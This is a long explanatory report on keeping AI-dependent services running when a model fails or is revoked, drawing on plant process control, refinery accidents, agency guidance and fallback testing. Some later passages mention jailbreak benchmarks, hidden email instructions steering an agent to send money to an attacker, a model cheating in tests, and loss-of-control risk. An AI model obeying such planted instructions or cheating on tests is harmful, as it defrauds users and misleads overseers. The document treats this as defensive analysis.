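The basic unit of process control is the feedback loop, which compares one measurement, such as a temperature, with a target and moves one valve to close the gap. A large plant has hundreds of these loops or more. Above them, a model predictive controller uses a mathematical model of the process to forecast its behaviour and adjusts the targets of many loops together. Some plants add an optimiser, which calculates the most profitable targets.

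| Layer | How often it typically acts | What the plant loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Every few hours | Targets slowly go out of date |
| Model predictive controller | Every minute or so | The plant has to run further from its limits, which costs money |
| Feedback loops | Every second or faster | Operators have to move the valves themselves |
| Safety system | Only when a measurement passes a limit | The last automatic protection, so the plant may have to stop |

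Operators in a control room supervise the first three layers and can take over any loop. The safety system has its own sensors, logic and valves, so a fault in the ordinary controls should not disable it. Like the recovery function in a Simplex design, it overrides everything else, but it can only shut equipment down. It may sit idle for years, so engineers have to test it regularly.

The upper layers change the targets, and the control loops operate the valves. Suppose a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by boiling them, has to keep impurities in its product below 2%. A predictive controller reacts to disturbances early, so the plant might safely aim for 1.9%. Without it, the column would still work, but operators might aim for 1.5% to leave a wider margin, and burn extra fuel making the product purer than the customer needs.

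### What happens when the top layer stops

The loss of a predictive controller typically goes as follows, though the times here are only examples:

1. While it is working, the controller adds one to a counter every 30 seconds. A timer in the plant's main control system, called a watchdog, restarts each time the number changes.
2. The controller stops. After two minutes without a new number, the watchdog times out.
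3. Every loop that was taking its target from the controller drops to a mode that engineers chose for it in advance. This is called mode shedding. Most loops drop to automatic, in which they keep working towards a fixed target. A few may drop to manual, in which the valve stays put until an operator moves it.
4. The loops in automatic hold the last target they received.
5. An alarm sounds, and the operator's screen shows the new mode of each loop.
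6. The loops stay in these modes until the operator hands them back to the controller.

Each control loop in the plant has its own fallback, whereas the solar telescope's fallback chain moves the whole system down one level at a time. A company that uses one model for many jobs could copy the plant's approach. If it lost the model, it might use templates for appointment reminders, send complaints to staff, and pause archive sorting.

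A watchdog, like the telescope's probes, would not detect a revoked model that still answers. But plant operators can also switch off the upper layers by hand, and the loops then shed in the same way.

Holding the last target is safe for a while. In the column example, the loops would keep holding impurity at 1.9% with no higher layer adjusting for disturbances in advance, so the operator should soon move the target back to 1.5%. How soon depends on how quickly conditions change. A target that suits a cold night may be wrong by noon, and an operator who expects a revocation to last 18 days needs a set of targets that people can maintain without the model.

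### Bumpless transfer

A change of controller can disturb a plant even if both controllers are good. A common type of feedback loop calculates its output, the valve position, as

$$u = K_p e + I$$

Here $e$ is the current gap between the target and the measurement, and $K_p$ sets how strongly the loop reacts to that gap. $I$ is a running total of past gaps, which lets the loop compensate for steady influences that nobody measures directly, such as heat leaking from a pipe.

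Suppose another controller has been holding the valve at 62% open, and $K_p e$ is 5% when the loop takes over. For the valve to stay where it is, $I$ must be 57%. If $I$ is still 40% from the last time the loop controlled the valve, the loop's first output will be 45%, and the valve will suddenly close by 17 percentage points although nothing in the process has changed. The loop would eventually correct this, but if the valve supplies cooling water to a reactor, the reactor could overheat first.

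Engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer. While the loop is on standby, it keeps recalculating $I$ from the valve's actual position, so its first output matches the other controller's last one.

Matching the last output makes the switch smooth, but it assumes that the last output was roughly right. That assumption is reasonable if a government revoked the model for legal reasons and the model was working well. If the operator withdrew the model because it was making bad decisions, the new controller should move to a target known to be safe, at a rate the equipment can tolerate. For example, going from 158°C to 150°C at half a degree a minute takes 16 minutes.

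### The hidden state of an AI controller

An AI controller's equivalent of $I$ is whatever it has worked out or planned that does not appear in its latest command. Suppose an AI has let a storage tank fall to 30% full to make room for a delivery at 2 pm. If the AI is revoked at 1 pm and its replacement has a standing target of 60%, the replacement will start refilling the tank just before the tanker arrives. Holding the tank at 30% would be right only until the delivery. The replacement can't work out the plan from the tank's level alone.

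A language model's hidden state also includes its reasoning, which a substitute may be unable to read. Opus 4.8, for example, could not read Fable 5's. A simple control loop has one hidden number, which engineers can calculate from the valve position, but they cannot work out an AI's plan from its last command in the same way.

The operator can instead have the AI keep a current record of its plan, like an office agent's case summaries. For the tank, the record would give the target, the reason for it and when it expires. The operator can also run the substitute in the background, feeding it the same sensor readings and comparing its proposals with the primary's commands. This keeps the substitute up to date on the plant's state and reveals disagreements before a switch, but the operator has to pay for two models.

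### DeepMind's data-centre cooling

An early AI controller for large industrial equipment had several of these features. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, put neural networks in direct control of cooling at several Google data centres. An earlier system had made recommendations since 2016, but staff found carrying them out too much work.

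Every five minutes, the new cloud-based AI system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose the best one that met its safety limits. The local control system checked each action against its own limits before carrying it out. If the AI broke a safety limit, the system automatically switched to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid a jolt. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the cooling then went back to its previous rules.

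Those rules were on site, so they would have survived the loss of the cloud service as well as the model. At launch the AI used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the historical baseline, and nine months later it used about 30% less. If the old rules still performed at that baseline, returning to them would have raised energy use by about 14% at launch (from 88 to 100) and by 43% nine months later (from 70 to 100). The increase tripled because the AI had improved, even though the rules had not become worse.

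Some of that penalty was avoidable. Staff had learned from the earlier system to spread the cooling load over more machines, and the new system learned to use winter weather to produce colder water. Engineers could add both lessons to the conventional rules, making them a better fallback than the rules the AI had replaced. These are Google's own figures for its own buildings, and Gamble and Gao do not report how often the system fell back or how well the cooling worked during those periods.

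A chemical plant in Japan would have to fall back on manual control rather than older automation. In early 2022, Yokogawa and JSR let an AI that had learned by trial and error run a distillation column there for 35 days, and the plant adopted it permanently the following year. Staff had previously adjusted the column's valves by hand because conventional controllers could not manage the job. If the plant lost the AI, it would depend on people who still knew how to run the column.

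A plant can use its own records to measure what its advanced controller is worth. Most plants keep a database of past readings, called a historian, which can also store the mode of each control loop. Engineers can count the hours when the controller was off and compare energy use and product quality between those hours and the hours when it was on. They should compare similar periods, because operators tend to switch a controller off when the plant is already in trouble, which would make the fallback look worse than it is.

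### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the 2007 final report by the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, workers were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after a month of maintenance. Under the written procedure, they were supposed to set the valve that drained the tower to automatic, with a target of 50% on the level gauge. Instead, the operator controlled the valve by hand, opened it for three minutes that morning and closed it. Liquid then flowed into the tower for about three hours while none came out.

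The level gauge covered only part of the bottom nine feet of the tower. Once the liquid rose above that range, the gauge gave readings that were wrong and falling.

| Time | Level on the gauge | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 am | 93% (8.65 feet) | 67 feet |
| 11:50 am | 88% (8.4 feet) | 98 feet |
| 12:42 pm | 80% (8 feet) | 140 feet |
| 1:04 pm | 78% (7.9 feet) | 158 feet |

At 1:14 pm liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower. The relief valves opened, as they should at high pressure, but they led to an old drum with a chimney open to the air. About 7,600 gallons of flammable liquid came out of the chimney, and the vapour exploded six minutes after the valves opened.

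The feedback loop might have prevented this even with the faulty gauge. All four readings in the table are well above 50%, so a loop in automatic mode would have kept opening the drain valve. The operator saw a level that was high but falling, which looked reassuring. His screen also showed how much liquid was leaving the unit but not how much was entering, so he could not easily see the mismatch.

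The operators told investigators that they often overfilled the tower and used manual control to reduce swings in its level. The level had swung sharply in 14 of the 19 startups since April 2000, including this one, and operators knew that running the tower empty could wreck the furnace. In 15 of the 19 startups, the level went above the gauge's range. The high-level alarm was on for more than 50 hours in total, so an alarm that stayed on throughout the last startup would not have seemed unusual.

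None of the 18 earlier startups had caused an explosion, and managers had not investigated any of them as abnormal. A degraded mode can therefore appear to work many times while its users learn the wrong lesson. An AI operator that often falls back to manual work should review those periods even when nothing went wrong, and check whether staff are following the plan or have invented their own.

Manual control was only part of the cause. A second alarm failed, a supervisor had stopped checks of critical alarms for lack of time, and one person was watching three units from the control room. BP's own investigation named four critical factors, including the design of the chimney and the decision to put workers' trailers nearby, according to Oil and Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006). The CSB blamed "organizational and safety deficiencies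 at all levels of the BP Corporation" in its summary, *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*.

### The risk of restarting

The accident also shows a drawback of using a safe stop as the fallback, since a plant that stops has to start again. Amoco, which owned the refinery before BP, studied 15 years of its own operations and found in 1996 that incidents were ten times as likely during startup as during normal running. If that ratio applies to each hour, a 12-hour restart carries as much risk as five days of normal operation. A plant that shut down whenever it lost its AI optimiser would take that risk to avoid a modest loss of efficiency.

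It is hard to tell how much of the extra danger comes from manual control. In an alert to plants restarting after Hurricane Harvey, the CSB (2017) noted that operators run many automatic systems manually during startup. Temperatures, pressures and flows are also changing, which would be dangerous under any controller. The startup figure therefore cannot be applied to a plant that is running steadily when its operators take over.

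### Milford Haven

The opposite mistake is to keep running for too long. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires struck Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The CSB's report on Texas City lists this as a startup accident, but *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by the British regulator HSE, mainly describes people struggling to control a disturbed plant. One cause it identifies is a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it as open. It also criticises attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down.

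As at Texas City, the operators were working from false information. Their screens gave no overview of the process, and the large number of alarms made their response less effective. More operators, or more skilled ones, would still have seen the valve wrongly displayed as open.

A human takeover after an AI is revoked can achieve less if the staff rely on the same sensor as the AI, because a fault in that sensor defeats both. This is a common-cause failure. Staff need a second way to check important readings, and screens designed for running the process rather than watching an AI run it. They also need a limit at which they must stop trying to save production, preferably set before anybody is under pressure.

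Investigators studied both of these extreme cases because they went badly. The accidents show how a degraded mode can fail, but not how often it does, because nobody wrote a report on the many hours in which operators ran equipment manually without harm.

### What government agencies ask for

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment. According to that guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), predictive machine learning typically runs close to the equipment, while language models typically run on business networks. Losing a language model like Fable 5 would therefore disrupt a typical plant's reports and planning long before it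 affected the physical equipment.

The guidance is voluntary. Its main requests about fallbacks are:

- Every process that uses AI should have a failsafe that returns it to traditional automation or manual operation.
- Operators should set thresholds for going back to systems without AI, for example when the AI's output is no longer good or safe enough.
- Safety procedures and incident plans should cover the AI's failure, including how to bypass or replace it.
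- Staff should keep the skills to run equipment without AI, and should learn to check its output with other sensors or their own senses.

Google's data centres could easily have met the first request because they still had their old rules. The Japanese column could meet it only with human operators. CISA accepts either conventional automation or manual operation, but automation can run for months, while a few operators may be exhausted within days. A plant that relies on manual operation should therefore also work out how long its staff could sustain it.

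The thresholds depend on output quality, so they would not detect a revocation, but other parts of the guidance are more applicable. CISA recommends an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, which an operator could use to identify within minutes what a revocation order affected. It also suggests asking vendors whether their products can work on site without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud, and making sure the operator controls when AI features are on or off.

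In a passage about data, CISA warns that foreign companies may have to obey their own governments, even against a customer's interests. The same risk affected access in June 2026, when the American order also cut off Anthropic's customers in the six other countries whose agencies had signed the guidance.

CISA advises against letting AI control equipment without a person involved, and says that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Keeping people involved would also give them regular practice, which would partly address Bainbridge's concern about lost skills. It helps less if they only approve the AI's suggestions, because approving a valve setting gives them less practice than working one out.

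Some uses of AI leave plenty of time for a fallback. CISA gives a fictional example of a system that predicts generator failures 30 days in advance. If such a system worked perfectly and its operator lost it for 18 days, it would already have warned of every failure due within 30 days of the loss. Warnings of failures due between days 30 and 48 would be late, but the system could still give at least 12 days' notice of each once it returned on day 18. A system that adjusts a furnace every minute doesn't leave that much time, so it should get a tested fallback first.

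### Giving a substitute less authority

A plant can also keep using AI but give it less authority. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test the advice that language models give plant operators, and defines three levels of authority. At the lowest, the model may explain a problem and recommend checks. At the middle level, it may propose limited corrections for a person to approve. At the highest, it may propose its own actions within fixed limits. Its authority can shrink when the evidence is poor or conditions are abnormal, and the model cannot extend it by arguing that the situation requires more.

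These levels would make a good degraded mode for a substitute model. If the primary had the highest level of authority, the substitute could start at the lowest and move up as it passed tests on the plant's own cases. Meanwhile, staff would have to do the work that the substitute could only recommend.

The tests judge a model's proposed action separately from its diagnosis. A model might recognise that a reactor is losing cooling and still recommend a step that relies on a faulty flow meter or violates a procedure. A proposal that fails any of the main safety checks gets no overall score, so a good diagnosis cannot make up for a dangerous action. "Verify", "hold" and "escalate" count as valid answers, and in one test case the model has to refer the problem to someone with more authority instead of acting. A weaker substitute could therefore pass by recognising when to ask for help, even if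 it solved fewer problems than the primary.

Misra and colleagues built the tests for only two types of equipment, a chemical reactor and a distillation column, and they present no evidence from a working plant. An operator would have to add its own procedures and limits to the tests, and have its engineers check them, before using the results to decide how much a substitute may do.

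## Whether fallbacks are tested as rigorously as primaries

Standards for fallbacks differ widely across aviation, process control and AI. Under the draft of ASTM F3269, an aircraft's recovery function must meet the assurance level that the task it takes over would require. In a chemical plant, engineers set a limit on how often the safety system may fail when needed, and schedule proof tests to stay within it. In a proof test, a technician might feed a false high-pressure reading to a sensor and check that the shut-off valve closes. In an AI service, the fallback is often only a second model name in a configuration file.

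*ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a router that reads its fallback chain from a file. Adding a supplier to the file takes a minute, and the file need not record whether anyone has tried the supplier's model on the service's own work.

The older fields do not always meet their own standards. At the Texas City refinery, a supervisor had stopped the checks of critical alarms for lack of time. But because the refinery had an established set of checks, investigators could see what it had skipped.

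AI primaries do not get very formal tests either. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) covers 157 organisations with at least 100 employees. Only about a quarter ran real-time quality checks on live traffic, and 17% had no dedicated evaluation tools. However, users test a primary informally by using it and complaining when it goes wrong, and a fallback gets no such testing while it is unused.

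### What surveys show about testing

No published survey seems to have asked organisations whether they test a fallback model. The nearest figures concern stopping an AI system, which is only the first step in replacing it. In *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. Another 39% did not know whether such a process existed, and 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident. Some of these respondents may work for organisations that have a good process they don't know about.

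The backup company Keepit surveyed 301 IT decision-makers on disaster recovery, a broader topic than replacing a model. CFOtech UK's *Keepit survey finds gap in AI disaster recovery plans* (2026) reports that 94% were confident their plans covered AI agents, while 32% tested the plans every month. Monthly testing is a demanding standard, so 32% is not obviously bad.

More organisations have tried to change models than have reported testing a fallback, and their experience gives some idea of what an untested switch would be like. The software company Zapier surveyed 542 American executives and decision-makers early in 2026. As Flanigan (2026) reports in *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core*, 89% believed they could change AI vendor within four weeks. Two-thirds had tried, and 58% of those had failed or needed much more effort than they expected, which is 38%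 of all respondents. Since only 11% lacked confidence in a four-week switch, at least 27% had run into trouble and were still confident. They could be right, since a difficult move may still fit into four weeks, but a switch that took the full four weeks would have finished after Fable 5 was back, which took 18 days. Zapier also sells software that makes such moves easier, so it has a commercial reason to stress the difficulty. IBM (2026) also found that 71% of the 1,000 senior executives it surveyed thought changing their main AI vendor or model would be difficult.

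*Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports on companies that had replaced the model in a working system within the past year while keeping the application around it. Of respondents at these companies, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of engineering beyond changing the model, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% said it was close to a configuration change. Another finding was that 45% said their company either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the original model.

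These companies chose when to switch and presumably wanted a model at least as good as the old one. An emergency substitute can be worse and still be useful, so preparing one might take less work. But some of the companies solved their problem by returning to the old model, which an operator cannot do if that model has been revoked.

### Why a standby needs repeated tests

People usually notice within minutes when a primary breaks, but a failure in a standby can go unnoticed until the next test. The time between tests therefore largely determines how much of the time the standby is broken.

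Suppose that hidden faults arrive at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, and that a test every $T$ years finds and fixes any fault at once. Just after a test, the standby works. The chance that it has broken by time $t$ after the test is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$. Averaging this over the interval between two tests gives the share of time for which the standby is unavailable:

$$U = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right)dt = 1 - \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}$$

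When $\lambda T$ is small, this is close to $\lambda T/2$. A fault is then equally likely to occur at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

| Time between tests | Share of time broken, with one hidden fault a year | Share of time broken, with four a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 37% | 75% |
| Three months | 12% | 37% |
| One month | 4% | 15% |
| One week | 1% | 4% |

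If the primary has a 5% chance of revocation in a given year, as in the earlier example, an operator that tests its fallback once a year has about a 1.8% chance of losing the primary and finding the fallback broken. That is slightly worse than the 1.5% risk from shared causes in that example. Testing monthly cuts the 1.8% to 0.2%. To bring the fallback's own average chance of being broken down to one in 1,000, the figure in the FAA's rule on latent failures, the operator would have to test it about every 18 hours.

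The formula assumes that each test finds every fault, which is optimistic. Suppose a weekly test sends the fallback one short question and reveals only half of the kinds of fault that occur, while a full rehearsal once a year finds the rest. With one hidden fault a year in total, the fallback is broken about 22% of the time, instead of the 1% that the formula gives for weekly testing. Making the weekly test more thorough would help far more than running it daily.

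Repairs also add to the time a fallback is unavailable. One fault a year that takes two weeks to fix adds almost 4 percentage points, however quickly a test finds it. GitLab allows one to two weeks even for a simple change of model, so for an operator that tests weekly, repairing a fault may take longer than finding it.

### Where faults hide in an AI fallback

Software does not wear out like a valve, but a fallback can break because people change the things around it.

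| Hidden fault | How it arises | A test that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Expired key | The password for the second supplier lapses | One real request a day |
| Retired model | The supplier withdraws the model named in the file | The same daily request |
| Changed prompt | Staff tune the prompt on the primary and never try it on the fallback | A set of saved cases, run after every change |
| New tool | The primary gains a tool that the fallback cannot use correctly | A task that calls every tool |
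| Insufficient quota | Traffic grows, but the fallback's allowance stays the same | All the traffic, at a busy hour |
| Missing history | The router passes on only the user's latest message | A switch in the middle of a conversation |

Fine-tuning the primary model, which means training it further on a company's own examples, can create another gap between it and the fallback. A fallback that hasn't had this training may still answer every request, but less well. PayPal's head of AI product, Ren Zhang, told VentureBeat that after fine-tuning one model, "you have to now fine-tune again with the new model". PayPal now fine-tunes less, partly for this reason. The software company Box tests each model together with the code that gives it instructions and tools, because its technology chief, Ben Kus, expects that code to affect results more than the choice among leading models.

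Some of these faults produce no error message. Pandey and Singh began their research after a model supplier failed for eleven seconds. The router sent the request to a second supplier, which returned a well-formed answer, and every health check passed. But the substitute had received none of the earlier conversation, so the user had to start again. Monitoring that only detects downtime misses faults like this, as Shelby (2026) points out in *The AI Resilience Gap*.

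Pandey and Singh then made the primary fail 750 times on purpose. A language model judged whether the substitute recalled a fact from earlier in the conversation, such as an invented name. The substitute recalled it 99.2% of the time when the router forwarded the whole conversation, but almost never when the router forwarded only the latest message.

The poor result was inevitable, and it exaggerates the problem with existing routers. The paper describes how two popular routers, LiteLLM and Portkey, send the same request to the next supplier, and such requests normally include the conversation. Pandey and Singh also work for a company with its own router. The experiment is more useful as an example of a good test, because both versions would have passed a check for a successful response.

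Two further faults appeared only when 100 conversations ran at once. Several switches at the same moment corrupted the router's shared data. When the fallback had a low quota, the router's repeated attempts locked the service out permanently.

For example, suppose the fallback accepts 60 requests a minute and 100 conversations move to it together. If the router repeats each refused request every ten seconds, the fallback receives up to 600 a minute. If the supplier counts refused requests against the quota, the service may never get back below the limit and so stay locked out. The usual fix is to double the wait after each refusal and add a random delay, which spreads out the attempts. This stopped the lockout in Pandey and Singh's tests, but if the service normally needs 100 requests a minute, a quota of 60 will still leave a growing queue.

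### Safety evaluations that have gone stale

A supplier usually publishes a model's safety results when it releases the model. By the time an operator falls back to that model, attackers may have had a year to develop new methods.

*SoK* (2026) compares how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. It groups the models by whether they were released before or after HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The researchers also gave some of the older models extra safety training on HarmBench, but the newer models generally still resisted attacks better. Training an old fallback on a list of known attacks may therefore not be enough.

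*JailMeter* (2026), which covers 11 jailbreak methods and 12 models, also reports that attacks succeeded less often against newer models. Smaller models sometimes resisted better than larger ones, but often because they could not follow the attackers' complicated instructions. An operator could mistake this for good safety training, but a simpler attack might work on the same model.

The same test can give a different result on another day. Many open models receive the current date in their hidden instructions, and *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) measured the effect of changing only that date in six models with between 3 and 24 billion parameters. Moving between two dates in 2024–2026 switched a median of 6.6% of answers between right and wrong, and moving by one day switched 4.3%. Average scores changed by only about two percentage points because most of the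 switches cancelled out.

On one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, changing the date also caused 15–32% of the jailbreaks that Zahran and colleagues had reproduced to fail. A tester who tried those attacks on the wrong day would have recorded them as failures. None of the eleven evaluation tools the team examined fixes the date by default. When the team held the date and everything else fixed, the models gave identical answers each time.

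Larger models may be less sensitive to the date, but controlling for it takes little effort. An operator that compares its fallback's answers case by case should keep the date constant and record it with the results. Otherwise, it could spend days investigating a handful of new failures caused by a change of date. The operator should also compare whether answers are correct rather than whether the wording matches, since even the most consistent of the six models changed its wording in 38% of cases.

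A release evaluation also cannot cover tools that the operator adds later. Suppose a supplier tested a model in January as a chatbot. By June, the operator's primary model reads customers' emails and issues refunds, and the January model is its fallback. Hidden instructions in an email that could have made the fallback give a misleading answer in January's tests could now make it send money to an attacker, even if it is no easier to fool than before.

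*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader version of this argument. It applies hazard-analysis methods from other industries to an imagined AI laboratory that uses coding agents. One hazard it identifies is that safeguards can stop matching the model's abilities or freedom. This can happen without any single part failing, as reviewers get used to approving changes and small adjustments to permissions build up. The analysis uses public documents and includes no measurements, but it gives a good reason to repeat tests on the whole system.

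Laboratories retest earlier models mainly as a comparison for new ones, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8 when it tested Opus 5. These tests give operators useful new information about older models, but laboratories choose them to learn about the new model. It is unclear from their publications whether any laboratory repeats an older model's full safety evaluation on a schedule.

Smaller models may also get less scrutiny for dangerous abilities. OpenAI relied on tests of the larger gpt-oss model to conclude that both sizes stayed below its danger thresholds. This is reasonable for abilities such as helping to build a weapon, since a weaker model with similar training is unlikely to do better. But good results from a larger model don't show that a smaller one is honest or reliable. Google's cheaper Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon in Gray Swan's tests.

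### Amazon's case against fallbacks

Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), argues in AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* that companies should mostly avoid fallbacks. He uses the word more narrowly than this reference does, to mean using a different method to get the same result. He calls sending a request to another copy of the same system "failover", and he approves of it.

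His main example is an outage at Amazon's shop in about 2001. The website had begun to show delivery times for every product, using a database that could not handle all the traffic. Each web server therefore kept recent answers in a cache, a temporary local store, and queried the database directly if the cache failed. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, and queries from every server locked up the database. This took down the whole website and stopped Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which needed the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have missed the delivery times.

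Gabrielson draws five objections to fallbacks from cases like this. Fallbacks are hard to test because engineers cannot easily recreate the conditions of a real failure. The fallback can itself fail. It can make the outage worse. It usually involves a compromise nobody would accept on a normal day. It can also contain a bug for years, long enough for the people who wrote it to forget how it works.

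He would rather spend the effort making the primary more reliable. If a second method is necessary, he recommends running both all the time and choosing between their answers at random, so that neither can break unnoticed. He also suggests sending data out before anyone needs it. For example, Amazon's servers receive login credentials that stay valid for many hours, so they keep working if the system that issues the credentials fails.

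AWS does recommend some forms of degraded service. *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies*, which lists Gabrielson's article as related reading, recommends, for example, that a service whose main database is down queue customers' changes and apply them later. Queuing changes avoids the problem from 2001, a sudden load on another system.

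The 2001 outage has a possible parallel in AI. On 3 September 2026, Claude's trouble began at 9:26 am Eastern Time, Grok's at 9:30 and ChatGPT's at 10:43, according to *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026). Tauschek suggests that customers switching services, along with automatic retries, may have overloaded the services that still worked, but says the outages could equally have been unrelated. Grok's trouble began only four minutes after Claude's, which leaves little time for customers to have caused it. The explanation fits ChatGPT better, because its trouble began more than an hour after Claude's.

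No operator can test alone how a fallback will perform when many others switch to it at once. When Fable 5 went offline, Opus 4.8 was the obvious substitute for most of its users, but a drill the day before would have tested Opus 4.8 under its normal load. An operator can reduce the risk of overload by paying for reserved capacity or by choosing a fallback that fewer people will rush to.

### Services with no equal substitute

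Gabrielson prefers to make the primary more reliable, but that doesn't protect against revocation, which can remove a model that works perfectly. In June, Fable 5's users could choose only between a fallback and no service.

His argument for keeping two methods in constant use also assumes that a compromise acceptable in an emergency is acceptable every day. That is sometimes true. If Hua's results for everyday coding apply to an operator's work, the operator could keep both methods in use by permanently sending half of its jobs to Opus 4.8, and it would lose very little.

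Splitting work equally between the two models loses much more on harder tasks. On the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, Opus 5.5 succeeded only about half as often as Fable 5.2, so an equal split would lose the operator about ten successful projects in every hundred. Sending 5% of projects to Opus 5.5 would lose only one, and the operator would still find out within days if that model had stopped working. A small share of the traffic can therefore provide much of the benefit of constant use with far fewer failed projects.

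Some fallbacks, in their usual form, cannot take even a small share of the normal work. Gartner (2026), a research firm that advised companies during the June suspension, recommended "tested fallback" but warned that where a process depended entirely on a leading model's ability, the work might have to go back to people. Those people need to work regularly without the model to stay in practice. A safe stop also needs regular use, which designers can often build in. A driverless taxi could use its emergency parking controller every time it returns to the depot, and a care robot could finish every lift with the routine it would need if it lost its model.

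Gabrielson's worry that years can pass before anything triggers a fallback applies less to today's AI services, which fail often. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) cites counts by the network-testing company Ookla of days when users reported problems with a service at more than ten times its usual rate. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot had six such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Ookla calculated the usual rate over the whole period, so user growth would inflate the later figures. Even so, an operator that relied on Claude probably had several chances that quarter to see its fallback working and, if someone reviewed what happened, to learn from it.

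Outages test only part of what a revocation requires. Most end within hours, so they do not show whether staff can keep up for 18 days.

Gabrielson accepts that some systems need a fallback, and says Amazon uses those fallbacks in production as often as possible. For a service that might lose its model to a government order, this exception matters more than the general rule against fallbacks.

### Tests in proportion to the risk

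How much testing a fallback needs depends on the harm it could do if it failed. Similarly, Tan (2026) explains in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that how thoroughly developers of airborne software must qualify their tools depends on each tool's potential impact and on how critical the software is. For a program that summarises internal documents, it may be enough to send the fallback a request every day and run a set of saved cases every few months. An agent that pays customers needs most of the tests below.

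The most useful test is to send the fallback a fixed share of live traffic, perhaps 2% of tasks, chosen at random so that they include difficult ones. Each of these tasks should go to the fallback from start to finish, since changing models partway through adds problems of its own. Where a mistake would be serious, the fallback can work on a copy of the task while people and software act only on the primary's answer. This tests the fallback's decisions, but not whether it can complete real actions such as payments.

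If a model makes no serious mistake in $n$ independent tasks, the operator can be 95% confident that the model's true rate of such mistakes is below about $3/n$. After 300 tasks without a serious mistake, the rate is probably below 1%. A service that sends 20 of its 1,000 daily tasks to the fallback would reach 300 in 15 days. The result holds only for the configuration tested, so the count starts again after a significant change to the prompt or tools. An operator that changes its prompt every week would never reach 300 at this rate, and would have to send a larger share of tasks to the fallback or rely more on saved cases.

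Unannounced switch-offs test the router and the staff. Tauschek recommends exercises that disable a model supplier, a cloud region or a login service, and that measure switching time, answer quality and cost. The operator can start with a small group of users, and one person should be able to call the exercise off. Disabling a service that keeps someone safe would be reckless until the fallback has passed the same test in simulation.

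Blocking the connection only simulates an outage. To rehearse a revocation, the operator could leave the primary running and send staff a mock order late on a Friday. Staff would have to find every program that uses the model, decide who has the authority to switch it off, and check that nothing reconnects. Deciding who has that authority may take longest. In the public documents they studied, Carlucci and colleagues found someone with the power to expand a model's use, but nobody named with the power to restrict it.

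A full-load drill sends all traffic to the fallback for an hour or more. It is the only one of these tests that can show whether the quota is large enough, and it must run at a busy time to do so. An operator that cannot risk that could replay a recorded busy hour against the fallback, with real actions such as payments disabled. If the plan involves people, the drill should last at least a full shift, because a team can keep up for an hour by postponing its other work.

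Safety tests should cover the fallback as it would run in service, with the current prompt, tools, permissions and filters. Testers should include attacks published since the last test. They should also check the filters, because a classifier tuned to the primary's answers may miss the same harmful content when another model phrases it differently. If the fallback does worse than the primary, the operator can remove the fallback's riskiest tools in advance.

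Someone also has to keep the results up to date. Tan proposes a record for each piece of engineering work, which lists any fallback, the evidence it needs and whether it is ready for use. In a trial on the design of part of an aircraft wing, some calculated stresses looked acceptable but lacked an accuracy check that Tan had required in advance, so Tan referred them to an engineer's judgement instead of counting them as passes. An operator could likewise mark a fallback as not ready if its last test is too old, even if it has never failed.

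The drill should finish with a return to the primary, which can also fail. In February 2017, an AWS operator entered a wrong value and removed too many servers from the company's S3 storage service. Tauschek notes that recovery took more than four hours because AWS had not fully restarted those systems in years. For an AI service, the return involves clearing the queue and moving back any unfinished tasks and remaining users. After a real revocation, the operator should also run its saved cases on the restored model, which may have changed, before sending it all the traffic.

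## Choosing a fallback in advance, and what the rules require

Few organisations have the resources to prepare and test a fallback for every AI system they use, so they have to decide which systems need one most. In July 2026, Shelby proposed a way for British and European financial firms to make this choice. Those firms' regulators go further than most in requiring tested fallbacks, although most of their rules predate the idea that a government might withdraw a model overnight.

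### Shelby's four tiers

A firm using this method first lists every AI component behind each of its important services, including models inside products it has bought. For each component, it then assesses how badly the service would suffer if the component failed and what could replace it. Shelby calls a component substitutable if another model or supplier could take over with acceptable effort and time, degradable if the service could do without it for a while by going back to rules or manual work, and irreducible if it has no workable replacement.

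| Tier | Importance to the service | What could replace the AI | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Nothing | Inform the board, plan an exit and redesign the system so that something can replace the AI |
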